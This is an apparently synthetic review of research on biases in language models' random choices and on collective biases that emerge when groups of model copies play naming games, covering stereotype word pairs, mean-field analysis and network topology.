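These models are tiny by current standards, and most of them learned only from English text. It is also unclear what happens to the gap in larger models. It was smaller at 340 million parameters than at 57 million, but changed little between 340 and 850 million. More training did not remove the gap either. In the smallest model, it fell sharply at first and then slowly grew.

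The study also measured probabilities in running text, not in a choice between two names that both appear in the prompt. If a gap of 1 carried over fully to such a choice, the model would pick the one-token name 73% of the time. The real effect is probably smaller, because a model can copy either name from the prompt.

Token splitting cannot easily explain why M won in the Q-and-M game, because byte-pair vocabularies include every individual character. It could matter for made-up labels such as Tanaka's "hdsad" and "vokhg". A tokenizer may split one into more pieces than the other, so a model may treat them differently even if they look equally meaningless to a person.

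*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) compared whole tokenizers by training 14 models of about a billion parameters with the same architecture, starting weights and sources of text, but different tokenizers. The models then answered easy questions in altered forms, for example with typing errors, missing accents or decorative letters. On average, they lost 17% to 27% of their accuracy, depending on the tokenizer. Size made less difference. Three models with the same tokenizer and 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22%.

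So the choice of tokenizer alone can change a model's answers. But we can't tell from a loss of accuracy which of two equally good names a model would prefer. Neither Altıntaş and colleagues nor Lesci and colleagues tested groups of interacting models, so their work does not show that a tokenizer effect has ever decided what a group agreed on. A direct test would have groups choose between two equally common names, one that is a single token and one that is split into several.

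### Asking for a random choice

The largest biases appear when a prompt asks for a random choice. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls at temperature 1. It answered 42 in 78% of the calls, and 85 of the 100 numbers never appeared. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of calls. It answered heads in 85% of coin flips and G in 47% of requests for a random letter.

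When told not to pick its favourite, GPT-4o always complied but usually still strongly favoured one answer. Without 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls, and without 7, it picked 3 in 71%. Letters were the exception, because forbidding G spread the answers out, and the new favourite, K, came up in only about 16% of calls.

Other model families have different favourites, as the same request for a number from 1 to 100 shows:

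| Model | Favourite | Share of answers | Different numbers given |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 78% | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73 | 11% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 100% | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 89% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42 | 91% | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 33% | 18 |

GPT-5.4 chose much more evenly than the others, though it still gave 73 about 11 times as often as a fair draw would.

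The language of the prompt can also change which option a model picks. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test called RandomBench and ran it on seven recent models, with 50 trials per item. Qwen 3.6 Plus called heads in 32% of coin flips in English and 74% in Chinese. xAI's Grok 4 Fast called heads in 34% in English and 72% in Spanish. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered almost only tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, but mostly heads in French. Identical models could therefore favour one option in English and the other when the prompt is faithfully translated.

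RandomBench also replaced the labels A to D with geometric shapes, Greek letters or random tags. The choices stayed uneven, often more so than before, and the models developed new favourites. RandomBench also reports that more capable models chose less randomly. The evidence for this trend is weak because it comes from only seven models, and GPT-5.4, which was not among them, does not fit it well.

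The wording of a request can also change the bias. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked four models to simulate 101 coins whose probability of giving 1 ranged from 0 to 100%, with 100 calls per coin. When the prompt stated only the probability of 1, the share of 1s from Llama 3.1 70B was off by an average of 25 percentage points. When it stated the probabilities of both 1 and 0, the average error fell to 12 points. A perfect sampler would be off by about 3 points by chance. The best wording differed between models, and reasoning step by step before answering did not reliably help.

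### Why random choice fails

Raising the temperature has a limited effect because the gap between the scores for two answers can be very large. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls. The gap between the two scores was 14.75. By the softmax formula, a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2.

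Training to follow instructions appears to make the problem worse. Jang and colleagues measured the share of answers that would have to change to match the requested distribution, averaged over five tasks. For Qwen2.5 7B, this share was 0.20 before instruction training and 0.54 after it. The two versions received different prompts, so the researchers ran a second test with identical prompts, gradually adding the weight changes from instruction training. The share rose from 0.20 with none of the changes to 0.46 with all of them. Training the same base model further on code and other text without instructions did not increase the share.

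The models can describe a fair distribution. GPT-4o was nearly perfect when Jang and colleagues asked it to state the probabilities or to write 20 draws in one answer. But it listed the items in nearly the same order every time, so it was constructing a balanced list rather than drawing at random.

Yang and Zhang found something similar when they asked for several answers in one call. The first answer was as biased as usual, and later answers compensated for it. Asking a model about its own probabilities, or collecting many choices in one conversation, can therefore make a biased model look fair. Making a separate call for each choice avoids this problem.

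### Step-like answers

In their main experiment, Yang and Zhang asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. All eight models they tested nearly always answered "0" when the stated probability was below 50%, even at 49%, and nearly always answered "1" when it was above 50%. At 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 calls. Raising Gemini's temperature to its maximum of 2 made essentially no difference.

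The stated probability also overrode the model's preferences for words and positions. When the stated probability was 50%, Gemini favoured "sun" over "moon", especially when "sun" came first. When told to pick the first word 49% of the time, Gemini never picked it in any of the 11 pairs.

Another of their tests used counts instead of stated probabilities. A fragment of genetic sequence matched genes A and B equally well. Earlier, 1,000 fragments had matched A and 1,500 had matched B. The task was to choose a gene for the new fragment so that the final totals would reflect the real activity of the two genes. All five models in this test calculated that they should answer A 40% of the time, but then nearly always answered B.

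In a group, an agent's memory is also a record of counts, so if agents responded to it in the same way, small leads would reinforce themselves. But Tanaka's timing results fit copying better, so the step-like answers models give when asked to choose randomly may not carry over to a coordination game.

### Large biases and biases near the limit of detection

Most of the biases in these studies are easy to detect. If a model says heads 85% of the time, a standard test on 30 answers will detect the bias about 99% of the time. It takes even fewer answers to detect the bias of a model that says 42 most of the time.

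Near-even results are much less informative. In RandomBench, Grok 4 Fast called heads in 26 of 50 coin flips in Chinese, which is compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 65%. If the true rate were 55%, a standard test on 50 flips would detect the bias less than 10% of the time.

Under the conditions of the earlier table, a 55/45 bias in every message would be enough for the favoured option to win about 99% of runs with 24 agents. Most of the studies of random choice used between 50 and 200 calls per prompt, too few to detect a preference as slight as the 50.8% for M in the Q-and-M game.

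## Experiments: models agreeing on a name

Flint Ashery and colleagues ran naming-game experiments in which they recorded the names that copies of a model chose in isolation and the names that groups of those copies settled on. These experiments are the main evidence that a group can strongly favour an option that single copies hardly prefer.

The researchers used the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each group had 24 copies of one model. In the main experiment the copies chose among ten letters, and in a simpler one they chose between Q and M. The payoffs and the five-round memory were the same in both. In every prompt, the researchers described a game between Player 1 and Player 2 and asked what Player 1 should pick. They did not indicate that the partner changed from round to round.

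The researchers told the copies to think step by step, but they also asked for the answer before the reason and cut each reply off after six tokens, so in practice the copies chose without reasoning first. To check that the models understood the game, the researchers replayed recorded games and asked them about the rules, past moves and scores. Accuracy was nearly always above 80%. Llama 2 did worst, because it often miscounted its own past moves.

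### Which letters win

The researchers ran 40 groups each of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 27 of Claude and 20 of Llama 2. With all four models, the groups agreed on one of the ten letters. Several letters were about equally common at first, and then one quickly took over. Some letters won much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. If the letters were interchangeable, each should have won about a tenth of the runs.

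A model's first choices only partly explain which letters its groups favour. Copies of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 with empty memories clearly preferred some of the ten letters, while copies of Claude and Llama 2 showed no detectable preference. Yet groups of each model favoured certain letters, including some that isolated copies had picked less often than others.

In one case, when Llama 3 could choose from the whole alphabet, the first choices did predict the winner. Isolated copies overwhelmingly picked A, and the groups consistently settled on A. Briefly testing a single copy would have been enough to predict this. The pool of ten letters did not include A.

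The program reshuffled the list for every choice, so the order of the list cannot explain why one letter beats another. A position bias can still hide a preference for a letter.

The results for Q and M show how poorly first choices can predict the outcome:

| Model | M's share of first choices | Runs won by M | Runs won by Q |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% of 5,000 | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% of 10,000 | 40 | 0 |
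| Llama 2 | 50.1% of 10,000 | 36 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% of 10,000 | 26 | 14 |

(For Llama 2, the published count of Q choices is 4,090. This looks like a misprint for 4,990, which fits the reported p-value.)

None of the four shares differs significantly from 50%. Llama 3's first choices even lean slightly towards Q, which then lost every run.

The three Llama models clearly have a collective bias. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as Llama 2's 36 to 4 about once in five million attempts. Flint Ashery and colleagues also count Claude's 26 to 14 as a collective bias, but a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 8% of the time, so Claude may have had a moderate preference for M or no preference at all.

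The bias also depends on the options. In groups of Llama 3, X beat Y in all 40 runs and Alice beat Bob in all 40, while F and J split 24 to 16. The researchers also tried pairs of random six-character strings, keeping only pairs for which a single copy had almost no preference. Groups of Llama 3 still favoured one string, and did so again when the researchers rewrote the prompt as a narrative or as bullet points.

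### How the preference for M appears

To find the source of the bias, Flint Ashery and colleagues measured how Llama 3.1 chose between Q and M after each history a copy was likely to have early in the game.

By its second interaction, a copy has one round in memory. It repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. Averaged over the four possible histories, the probability of choosing M was 0.487, which the researchers count as even.

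That average combines two different switching rates. After a mismatch, a copy that had played M switched to Q with probability 0.995, while a copy that had played Q switched to M with probability 0.951. The model slightly favoured Q at this stage, even though Q eventually lost. Flint Ashery and colleagues warn that anyone predicting the winner from these responses would get it wrong.

Copies that remembered only one round would also never agree. If every copy repeats its letter after a match and switches after a mismatch, a copy playing M and a copy playing Q trade letters when they meet, so the number playing each letter stays the same. Copies have to weigh more than one round for the group to move towards agreement, and M gains its advantage from that weighing.

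By the third interaction, a copy remembers two rounds. The table below pairs each of the eight most likely histories with its mirror image, in which every Q and M is swapped. Each round is written with the copy's own letter first and its partner's second.

| History | Chance of picking M | Mirror image | Chance of picking Q |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| M–Q, then Q–M | 0.848 | Q–M, then M–Q | 0.451 |
| Q–Q, then Q–M | 0.936 | M–M, then M–Q | 0.841 |
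| M–M, then M–M | 0.999 | Q–Q, then Q–Q | 0.989 |
| Q–M, then M–M | 1.000 | M–Q, then Q–Q | 0.996 |

If the model treated the letters alike, the two probabilities in each row would be equal. The probability for M is higher in every row, and the gap is by far the largest in the first row, where a copy has failed to match, switched letters and failed again. It then plays its latest partner's letter 85% of the time if that letter was M, but only 45% of the time if it was Q. The published p-values imply roughly 1,000 choices per history, so chance cannot explain a gap this large.

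The average probability of M over all eight histories is 0.563. The first row contributes 78% of the excess over 0.5, the second row 19%, and the last two rows together 3%. The preference for M therefore appears mainly when a copy's memory contains conflicting evidence. When the evidence clearly favours either letter, the copy chooses that letter.

The bias also changes from round to round, unlike the constant tilt in Tanaka's model. In log-odds, it is about 0.03 towards M when the memory is empty, between about 0.6 and 1.2 towards Q after one round, and mostly between 0.5 and 1.2 towards M after two. These figures are rough where the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, but the change of direction is clear.

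Later pairings amplify the advantage. If two copies each pick M with probability 0.563, they match on M in about 32% of meetings and on Q in about 19%. Since copies almost always repeat a letter that has just matched, more of them then play M than Q. Their next partners see M more often and also lean towards M when their own memories are mixed. Mixed memories are most common early on, while the group is still divided, so the preference has the most influence then. Later, most memories contain mainly M, and a copy would choose M even without a preference for it.

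A bias of this size could plausibly produce 40 wins out of 40. If every choice favoured M by 56.3 to 43.7, Tanaka's formula with α = m = 1 would give M a 99.8% chance of winning a run with 24 copies and a 91% chance of winning 40 in a row. The Moran version of the bias gives 95% and 15%. These are rough estimates because the real bias changes with memory. Flint Ashery and colleagues consider 0.563 conservative, because some partners will already have played more rounds and favour M more strongly.

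This kind of asymmetry also appeared in Llama 3.1 before instruction training. The researchers repeated the measurements on that version with the strings "XtmT2C" and "hsa1P6". The probability of "hsa1P6" was 0.506 with an empty memory, 0.630 at the second interaction and 0.592 at the third. However, this version hardly played the game, picking "hsa1P6" 53% of the time even after a match on "XtmT2C". The measurements show biased responses to memory, but they don't show what a group of such copies would agree on.

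### How much stronger one letter is

When M wins all 40 runs, the number of wins doesn't measure how much stronger M is. Another experiment measures this better. The researchers started with groups that already agreed on one letter and had nothing else in memory. They then added committed agents, which always played the other letter, and looked for the smallest number that could switch the whole group to that letter.

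| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

M was harder to dislodge than Q in all three Llama models, but the two letters were equally hard to dislodge in Claude, which fits the weak evidence of a bias in Claude's 26 to 14 result. The Llama 3 figures are not directly comparable with the others, because its copies remembered only three rounds and the researchers ran each condition three times instead of ten.

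Groups of Llama 3.1 that agreed on Q switched to M without any committed agents. The third-interaction responses suggest why. After two matches on Q, a copy tried M 1.1% of the time, but after two matches on M it tried Q only 0.1% of the time. Copies that had matched once and then met the other letter were also more likely to switch to M (94%) than to Q (84%). Copies with five rounds in memory may respond differently, but the same two asymmetries would steadily move a group away from Q.

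### Speed of agreement

With ten letters to choose from, groups of 24 copies of every model except Llama 2 settled on a shared letter by population round 15, or within about 360 interactions. Neutral copying would take about 17 rounds on average to reach agreement if it started with two equally common letters, and 23 if it started with ten, so in a group this small the speed of agreement is weak evidence of how the copies learn.

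Larger groups are a better test of neutral copying. Flint Ashery and colleagues also ran groups of 200 copies of Llama 3, which agreed in a similar number of rounds to smaller groups. Neutral copying would need about 140 rounds with two letters and 190 with ten. Even if copying went twice as fast because both players learn from each meeting, it would still be much too slow to explain this agreement.

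The speed fits both a self-reinforcing process and a strong persistent bias. In a self-reinforcing process, the number of rounds needed for agreement grows roughly with the logarithm of group size, so 200 copies would take about 1.7 times as long as 24. A strong persistent bias also leads to logarithmic growth, because it multiplies the favoured letter's odds by a similar factor each round. Since Llama 3 had strong collective biases, we can't tell the two explanations apart from its speed alone. Timing the one near-even pair, F and J, at several group sizes would be a better test.

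In Tanaka's experiments, by contrast, the time to agreement grew about as fast as copying predicts. This could be because the prompts included a sparser record. Running both prompts on the same model would show whether copies agree faster when they also see their own moves and the payoffs, as in the Q-and-M game.

### Did the models already know the game?

The naming game and other coordination games appear in published research, and therefore probably in the models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the copies may simply have reproduced material from their training data. Overlap between a test and a model's training data is called data leakage. In their abstract, they go further than the title and call leakage the better explanation of the results.

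To test whether models recognise the game, the researchers showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what to do after a success, and how the game would end. Most of the models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful move, but they were less reliable at predicting that everyone would converge. In the printed example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 recognised a coordination game but did not mention the naming game specifically.

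Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation makes agreement trivial. They say its code has players keep only the matching word after a success, which makes another match on that word more likely whatever the model does.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that this update rule is a standard part of the naming game and treats all names alike. Llama 3.1's responses also count against the objection, because after a match, a copy still chose the other letter about 0.6% of the time. This would have been impossible if the program had removed that letter from its options.

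On leakage, the reply points out that the models misread the situation. The researchers asked eight models, five times each, whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. A model that believes this has no reason to apply what it may have read about populations. Its advice to keep repeating the first successful move would even prevent the whole population from agreeing, because different pairs would get stuck on different letters.

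The reply also cites the groups of Llama 3.1 that abandoned Q. This is strong evidence against a memorised script, since the models' own advice is to keep a letter that works. Flint Ashery and colleagues also argue that a copy following a script would ignore a minority of committed agents. This argument is weaker, because a copy that understood coordination games would also change letters if enough of its partners did.

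Leakage could explain why copies repeat a successful letter, and so partly why groups agree at all. But the payoffs alone may be enough to cause both. Anagnou and Salge (2026) note in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that the experimenters rewarded matching, and that such rewards are known to produce conventions.

Neither leakage nor the payoffs can explain why M beats Q. The payoffs are the same for both letters, and no theory of coordination games gives a reason to choose M. The preference comes from the weights, and so from training in a broad sense, but a model can pick up an uneven association with two letters from ordinary text without having read about this experiment. The reply is right that leakage explains collective bias less well than it explains the other results. But it overstates the case in calling that bias non-deterministic, because M won every run with two of the four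 models.

Anagnou and Salge count an agreement as a norm only if similar groups can settle on different outcomes. They judge that the ten-letter game meets this condition only weakly because of its collective bias. By the same standard, the agreement on M in the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 runs would not count as a norm, because none of those runs ended on Q.

### Later experiments

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, independently repeated the ten-name game with 12 open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Each group again had 24 copies of a model, and each copy remembered its last five rounds. Ten of the 12 models usually reached agreement, defined as matching names in at least 95% of the last 50 interactions.

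In the basic version, every copy saw the names in the same order. Six models met the criterion after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which they could. Full records survive for five of them, and in each, all of the first 20 interactions were matches on the first name in the list. The program also replaced any unreadable answer with the first name, which could have added to the effect.

Bin Tareaf then gave each copy the list in its own random order and replaced unreadable answers with a random name. The same five models now needed between 75 and 129 interactions. Google's Gemma 2 went from 130 interactions to 250. Qwen2.5 7B agreed in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before. A fixed list can therefore make a group seem to agree instantly when the copies are only picking the same position in the list. This supports reshuffling in the Q-and-M experiment.

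When the lists were shuffled, most of the models still settled on the same name as before. Bin Tareaf concludes that the copies share a preference for the name itself, regardless of its position in the list. The exception was a small model trained to reason, a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1. Its copies agreed just as fast as before, but on E instead of A.

A repeated winner does not show when the preference arises, so the evidence that the models have one from the start is incomplete. M also won every run in groups of Llama 3.1, but there the bias appeared only with memory. Counting first choices with shuffled lists would show whether Bin Tareaf's models, unlike Llama 3.1, have a preference from the start.

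Bin Tareaf also reports that all the models that agreed did so faster than simulated agents playing the classical naming game, which took a median of 2,076 interactions, or about 86 rounds. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' comparison, however, simulated agents agreed about as quickly as models that took no more than 15 rounds. The two simulations must differ, so whether language models seem unusually fast depends on which simulation they are compared with.

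Small changes to the prompt could determine whether a group agreed at all. Copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 never agreed in the basic version but always did when the prompt gave them a self-interested personality. Microsoft's Phi-3 agreed in 90% of runs when the prompt described the agent's personality in a sentence, but in none when it put the same description in a table. Bin Tareaf's audit is also relevant to the leakage dispute because it found that, across its five games, whether a model could name the game did not predict how it behaved.

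In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) tested networks of 16 copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, where each copy could meet only three others. The program shuffled the ten letters for every prompt. The researchers found no sign of a preference in 2,000 first choices. Many groups kept several letters in use instead of settling on one. The researchers analyzed how many letters survived, not which ones, so their analysis does not show whether this model has a collective bias.

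A rule based on what a copy's partners had recently played fitted the Gemini copies' choices better than one based on the copy's own past payoffs. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also gave 240 of the recorded histories to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini in 95% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 94%, compared with 10% expected by chance.

Despite this high agreement, groups of the three models could still pick different winners. In Llama 3.1, nearly four-fifths of the early preference for M came from a single pair of conflicting histories. Models could respond alike to clear evidence and still break ties differently, so the 5% or 6% of cases in which they disagreed may include those that most affect which name wins.

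*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) had different models from seven families play the naming game together. The stronger model's name became dominant, and within a family, the stronger a model was, the more influence it had. The study attributes this to models' tendency to choose the most common name in their memory, which is more pronounced in larger models.

In a group of identical models, a stronger tendency to follow the majority would make leads grow faster. It could also reduce the influence of a small preference, because fewer histories would produce a near-even choice. It is still unknown whether larger models therefore have weaker collective biases. Flint Ashery and colleagues measured first choices, responses to mirrored histories and winning names in the same study for Llama 3.1. Neither Bin Tareaf's study nor Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's measured all three, and both used models from 2025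 or earlier.

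## Simulations from measured responses: group size and networks

Live naming games rarely involve more than a few hundred copies, because every choice requires a call to the model. Flint and colleagues instead measured a model's responses once and simulated everything else. They could then vary group size from two agents to a million, a range Quadir gives in a statement for City St George's, University of London.

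### From a language model to a table of probabilities

One probability for each of the 1,365 memory states describes everything a copy might do in the two-word game. (A remembered round takes one of four forms, so memories of zero to five rounds add up to 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024.)

Flint and colleagues measured the probabilities as follows:

1. They wrote out the game's prompt for each memory state, including the past rounds and the score.
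2. The prompt required an answer in a fixed format, with the chosen word at a known position. They read the model's scores for the next token at that position.
3. They kept only the scores of the two allowed words and applied softmax at a temperature of 0.5. This gave q, the probability of the first word.
4. They stored all 1,365 values of q as the model's response policy.

The simulation picks two agents, looks up q for each one's memory state, draws their words at random and adds the round to both memories. A run with 10,000 agents and 1,000 population rounds involves 20 million choices, all made without running the model. The method would be impractical for the ten-letter game, where each round has 100 possible forms and a memory of five rounds has ten billion possible states.

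The simulations are accurate only if the stored probabilities are. Flint and colleagues tested these probabilities on Microsoft's Phi-4 with the words "his" and "her", collecting 1,000 generated answers for each of the 64 memory states that contain exactly three rounds. The answers differed from the stored probability at the 5% significance level in four states. About three would differ by chance, so the stored probabilities matched the model's answers well.

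They also compared simulated groups of several sizes with groups of live copies, using Phi-4 with two word pairs and Llama 3.1 with one. The results agreed closely, but there were only 50 live runs per group size for Phi-4 and 20 for Llama 3.1. With 20 runs, a share near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so this comparison could miss a moderate error.

### Amplified, new and reversed preferences

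The study covered Phi-4, GPT-4o, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each model played with eleven pairs of words, such as he/she, Black/White and old/young. Flint and colleagues took the pairs from a benchmark of social stereotypes because models were likely to treat the two words in a pair differently. The payoffs and memory length were the same as in the Q-and-M game. For each model, word pair and group size, they simulated 1,000 runs. A run ended when at least 98% of the last 3N interactions were matches, or after 1,000 rounds.

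In groups of 24, interaction changed the preferences of single copies in three ways, and both Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o showed all three:

- **Amplification.** Single copies leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups settled on "Mexican" even more often than single copies chose it.
- **Bias from neutral copies.** Single copies had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African".
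- **Reversal.** Single copies preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups settled on "gay" more often.

Flint Ashery and colleagues had found the second pattern with Q and M. The third is more troubling for anyone testing single copies, because a clear result can point to the wrong word.

The gap between a group's bias and that of its members varied by model. Single copies of GPT-4o and QwQ were close to neutral on most pairs. Groups of 24 GPT-4o copies had only mild biases, while the biases of QwQ groups ranged from almost none to very strong. For every pair, groups of Llama 3.1 settled on the same word in nearly every run. Single copies of all four models had nearly identical preferences for her/his, but groups of QwQ and Phi-4 favoured "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 favoured "his".

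### How the odds change with group size

GPT-4o's choice between "White" and "African" shows how a collective bias can grow from a neutral start. The table gives the share of simulated runs that ended on "African". The last two columns, which are not from the study, give a rough calculation of how well two theoretical curves fit these shares.

| Agents | Simulated share | Self-reinforcement, Φ(0.2√N) | Constant tilt under copying |
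|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0.599 | 0.635 | 0.570 |
| 10 | 0.720 | 0.736 | 0.720 |
| 100 | 0.981 | 0.977 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(In an earlier version of the paper by Flint and colleagues, the share for three agents was 0.626.)

The last column uses Tanaka's formula, with the tilt chosen to match the share for ten agents. The formula predicts that "White" would win about 0.01% of runs with 100 agents, but it won almost 2%. The bell curve fits better, which suggests that an early advantage reinforces itself. The time to agreement supports this interpretation, because in groups of intermediate size the most common time grew with the logarithm of N, as it does in the minimal naming game.

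For every model and word pair, the strong word's share rose with group size until it won every run that reached agreement. This took only two agents for Llama 3.1 with short/tall, but about 10,000 for QwQ with Black/White. "Every run" here means 1,000 out of 1,000, so the true exception rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000.

In self-reinforcing groups, these thresholds vary with the inverse square of the coefficient, so moderate differences between models can produce large differences in thresholds. With GPT-4o's coefficient of 0.2 for White/African, the weak word's chance falls to one in 1,000 at about 240 agents. A coefficient about six and a half times smaller would raise that threshold to 10,000 agents.

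Anagnou and Salge point out that above the threshold group size, repeated runs no longer produce different conventions. Agreement in these larger groups therefore fails their condition for a norm, although agreement in a smaller group of copies of the same model could meet it.

When choosing between "straight" and "gay", single copies of Llama 3.1 preferred "straight", and only groups of six or more favoured "gay". Flint and colleagues explain that in a small group, a word that gains an early lead quickly fills most copies' memories, so the outcome reflects the first choices. In a larger group, copies keep meeting partners who disagree for longer, so their responses to mixed memories have more time to affect the outcome.

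### Why large groups become predictable

In a very large group, chance averages out, and it is enough to track what fraction of the agents is in each memory state. Flint and colleagues write x_k for the fraction in state k and derive

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

This is called a mean-field equation because each agent in effect plays against the average of the population. In one unit of time, which is half a population round, each agent plays once on average. The term −x_k accounts for agents that leave state k when a new round enters their memory. The double sum accounts for agents that arrive in state k. An agent in state i meets one in state j with frequency x_i x_j, and moves to state k with probability P_k(i, j).

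That probability comes directly from the response policy. Suppose two agents with empty memories meet, and each outputs A with probability q. The first agent then has a memory of A from itself and A from its partner with probability q², a memory of A from itself and B from its partner with probability q(1 − q), and so on. There is one such equation for each of the 1,365 memory states, and a computer can solve them step by step, starting with every memory empty.

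A fixed point is a set of fractions at which arrivals and departures balance. Full agreement on A is a fixed point if an agent whose memory contains only A always says A. Whether a group stays in full agreement depends on what happens after a small disturbance. Suppose a few agents have a B in memory. When one of them meets an agent with only As, the B may drop out of the first agent's memory, or one of the two may say B and put it into both memories. The disturbance dies out if each such meeting leaves, on average, fewer than one memory containing a B, and spreads if it leaves more than one.

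To test this, Flint and colleagues calculate the largest eigenvalue of the equations near each point of agreement. It equals the average number of disturbed memories left by such a meeting, minus one. The agreement is stable if this value is negative and unstable if it is positive. For Llama 3.1, they report 0.255 for "straight" and −0.060 for "gay". If nearly all copies said "straight", the few exceptions would multiply, whereas agreement on "gay" would recover from small disturbances.

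When both agreements are stable, the outcome depends on where the group starts. The starting points that lead to an agreement form its basin of attraction. Every game starts with empty memories, so a very large group always follows the same path. If the responses were symmetric, this start would lie on the boundary between the two basins. Any asymmetry in the 1,365 responses can move the boundary and leave the start on one side of it.

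For GPT-4o, agreement on either option is stable in all eleven pairs. A large group that already agreed on "White" would keep that agreement, but a group that starts with empty memories ends up agreeing on "African" because it starts in the basin of attraction for "African". This also explains the bell curve. In a group of N models, early chance events move the group by an amount proportional to 1/√N, while its starting distance from the boundary between the two basins does not depend on N, so larger groups cross the boundary less often.

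For six of Llama 3.1's eleven pairs, by contrast, one agreement is stable and the other is unstable. The stable words are "gay", "she", "Black", "African", "Mexican" and "woman". Each names the group in its pair that has historically faced more discrimination, so the pattern may reflect training against stereotypes. Flint and colleagues think the original training text and later training probably both contribute to the biases, but they cannot separate the two.

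Large groups of Llama 3.1 never settle on one word for less/more, because agreement on either word is unstable. They also stay mixed for old/young, where agreement on "young" is unstable and the eigenvalue for "old" is almost exactly zero, on the border between stable and unstable. Small groups do agree on one word in both pairs, because chance can carry every agent to the same word at once.

### Why a constant bias cannot reverse a preference

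Suppose single copies prefer A, and the same preference applies at every later choice. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, uses a model of this kind for groups in which each copy sees the others' latest answers. If m is the average answer, with A counted as +1 and B as −1, then for a large group

m(t + 1) = tanh[β(J·m(t) + h)]

Here h is the constant preference, J is how strongly copies follow one another, and β is larger when their choices are less random. The function tanh has the same sign as its input. If h favours A, the first choices have a positive average m, so J·m + h is positive, and so is every later average. The group may favour A much more strongly than a single copy does, but it can never come to favour B.

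The argument extends to small groups and to other ways of using memory. Let a copy's log-odds of saying A be f + h, where f depends on its memory and treats the two words alike. With an empty memory, f is zero, so a first-choice preference for A means h is positive. Compare this group with an unbiased one, where h = 0, and give both the same pairings and random numbers. Assume that changing a B to an A in a copy's memory never makes the copy less likely to say A.

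In the first interaction, whenever an unbiased copy outputs A, its biased counterpart does too. The biased group's memories therefore have an A everywhere the unbiased group's do, and this stays true after every later interaction. So whenever the unbiased group ends on A, the biased group does too. By symmetry, the unbiased group ends on A in half of the runs that reach agreement. If both groups always reach agreement, the biased group ends on A at least half the time.

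The assumption about memory is mild in a game that rewards matching, so a reversal implies that the copies' bias depends on what they remember, as it did for Llama 3.1 with Q and M. Flint and colleagues note that the minimal naming game with a fixed bias can only amplify a preference, and they know of no earlier model of this type that produced a reversal.

A small change to that game is enough to produce one. Suppose each agent's first word is A with probability 0.55, but an agent that knows both words says A with probability r = 0.4. With a and b for the shares that know only A or only B, and c for the share that knows both, A's lead changes at the rate

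d(a − b)/dt = 2c[r(1 − b) − (1 − r)(1 − a)]

With r = 1/2, this reduces to the earlier equation, c(a − b). With r = 0.4, the bracket is 0.22 − 0.27 = −0.05 at the start, so A's lead shrinks as soon as some agents know both words, and B takes over in a large group. With only two agents, however, A wins 52.5% of runs, because the pair is more likely to start with a match on A (30%) than on B (20%). As with Llama 3.1 on straight/gay, first choices decide which word wins in the smallest groups, while responses to conflicting evidence decide it in larger ones.

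### Groups connected in networks

So far, any agent could meet any other. In deployed systems, agents may have only a few regular contacts. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, took the response policies from the earlier study and placed 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents on four types of network:

- a fully connected network, which is the same as random mixing
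- a regular network, where each agent has four randomly chosen neighbours
- a network with hubs, where most agents have few neighbours and some have up to 100 (about nine on average in a group of 10,000)
- a more even network, with about five neighbours on average and hardly any hubs

Each combination was run 1,000 times, or 300 times for the largest groups, for up to 100,000 rounds. Of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, 42 always reached agreement. In 40 of these, the same word won most runs on every network and at every size. The word that wins most runs under random mixing therefore usually wins most runs on a network too.

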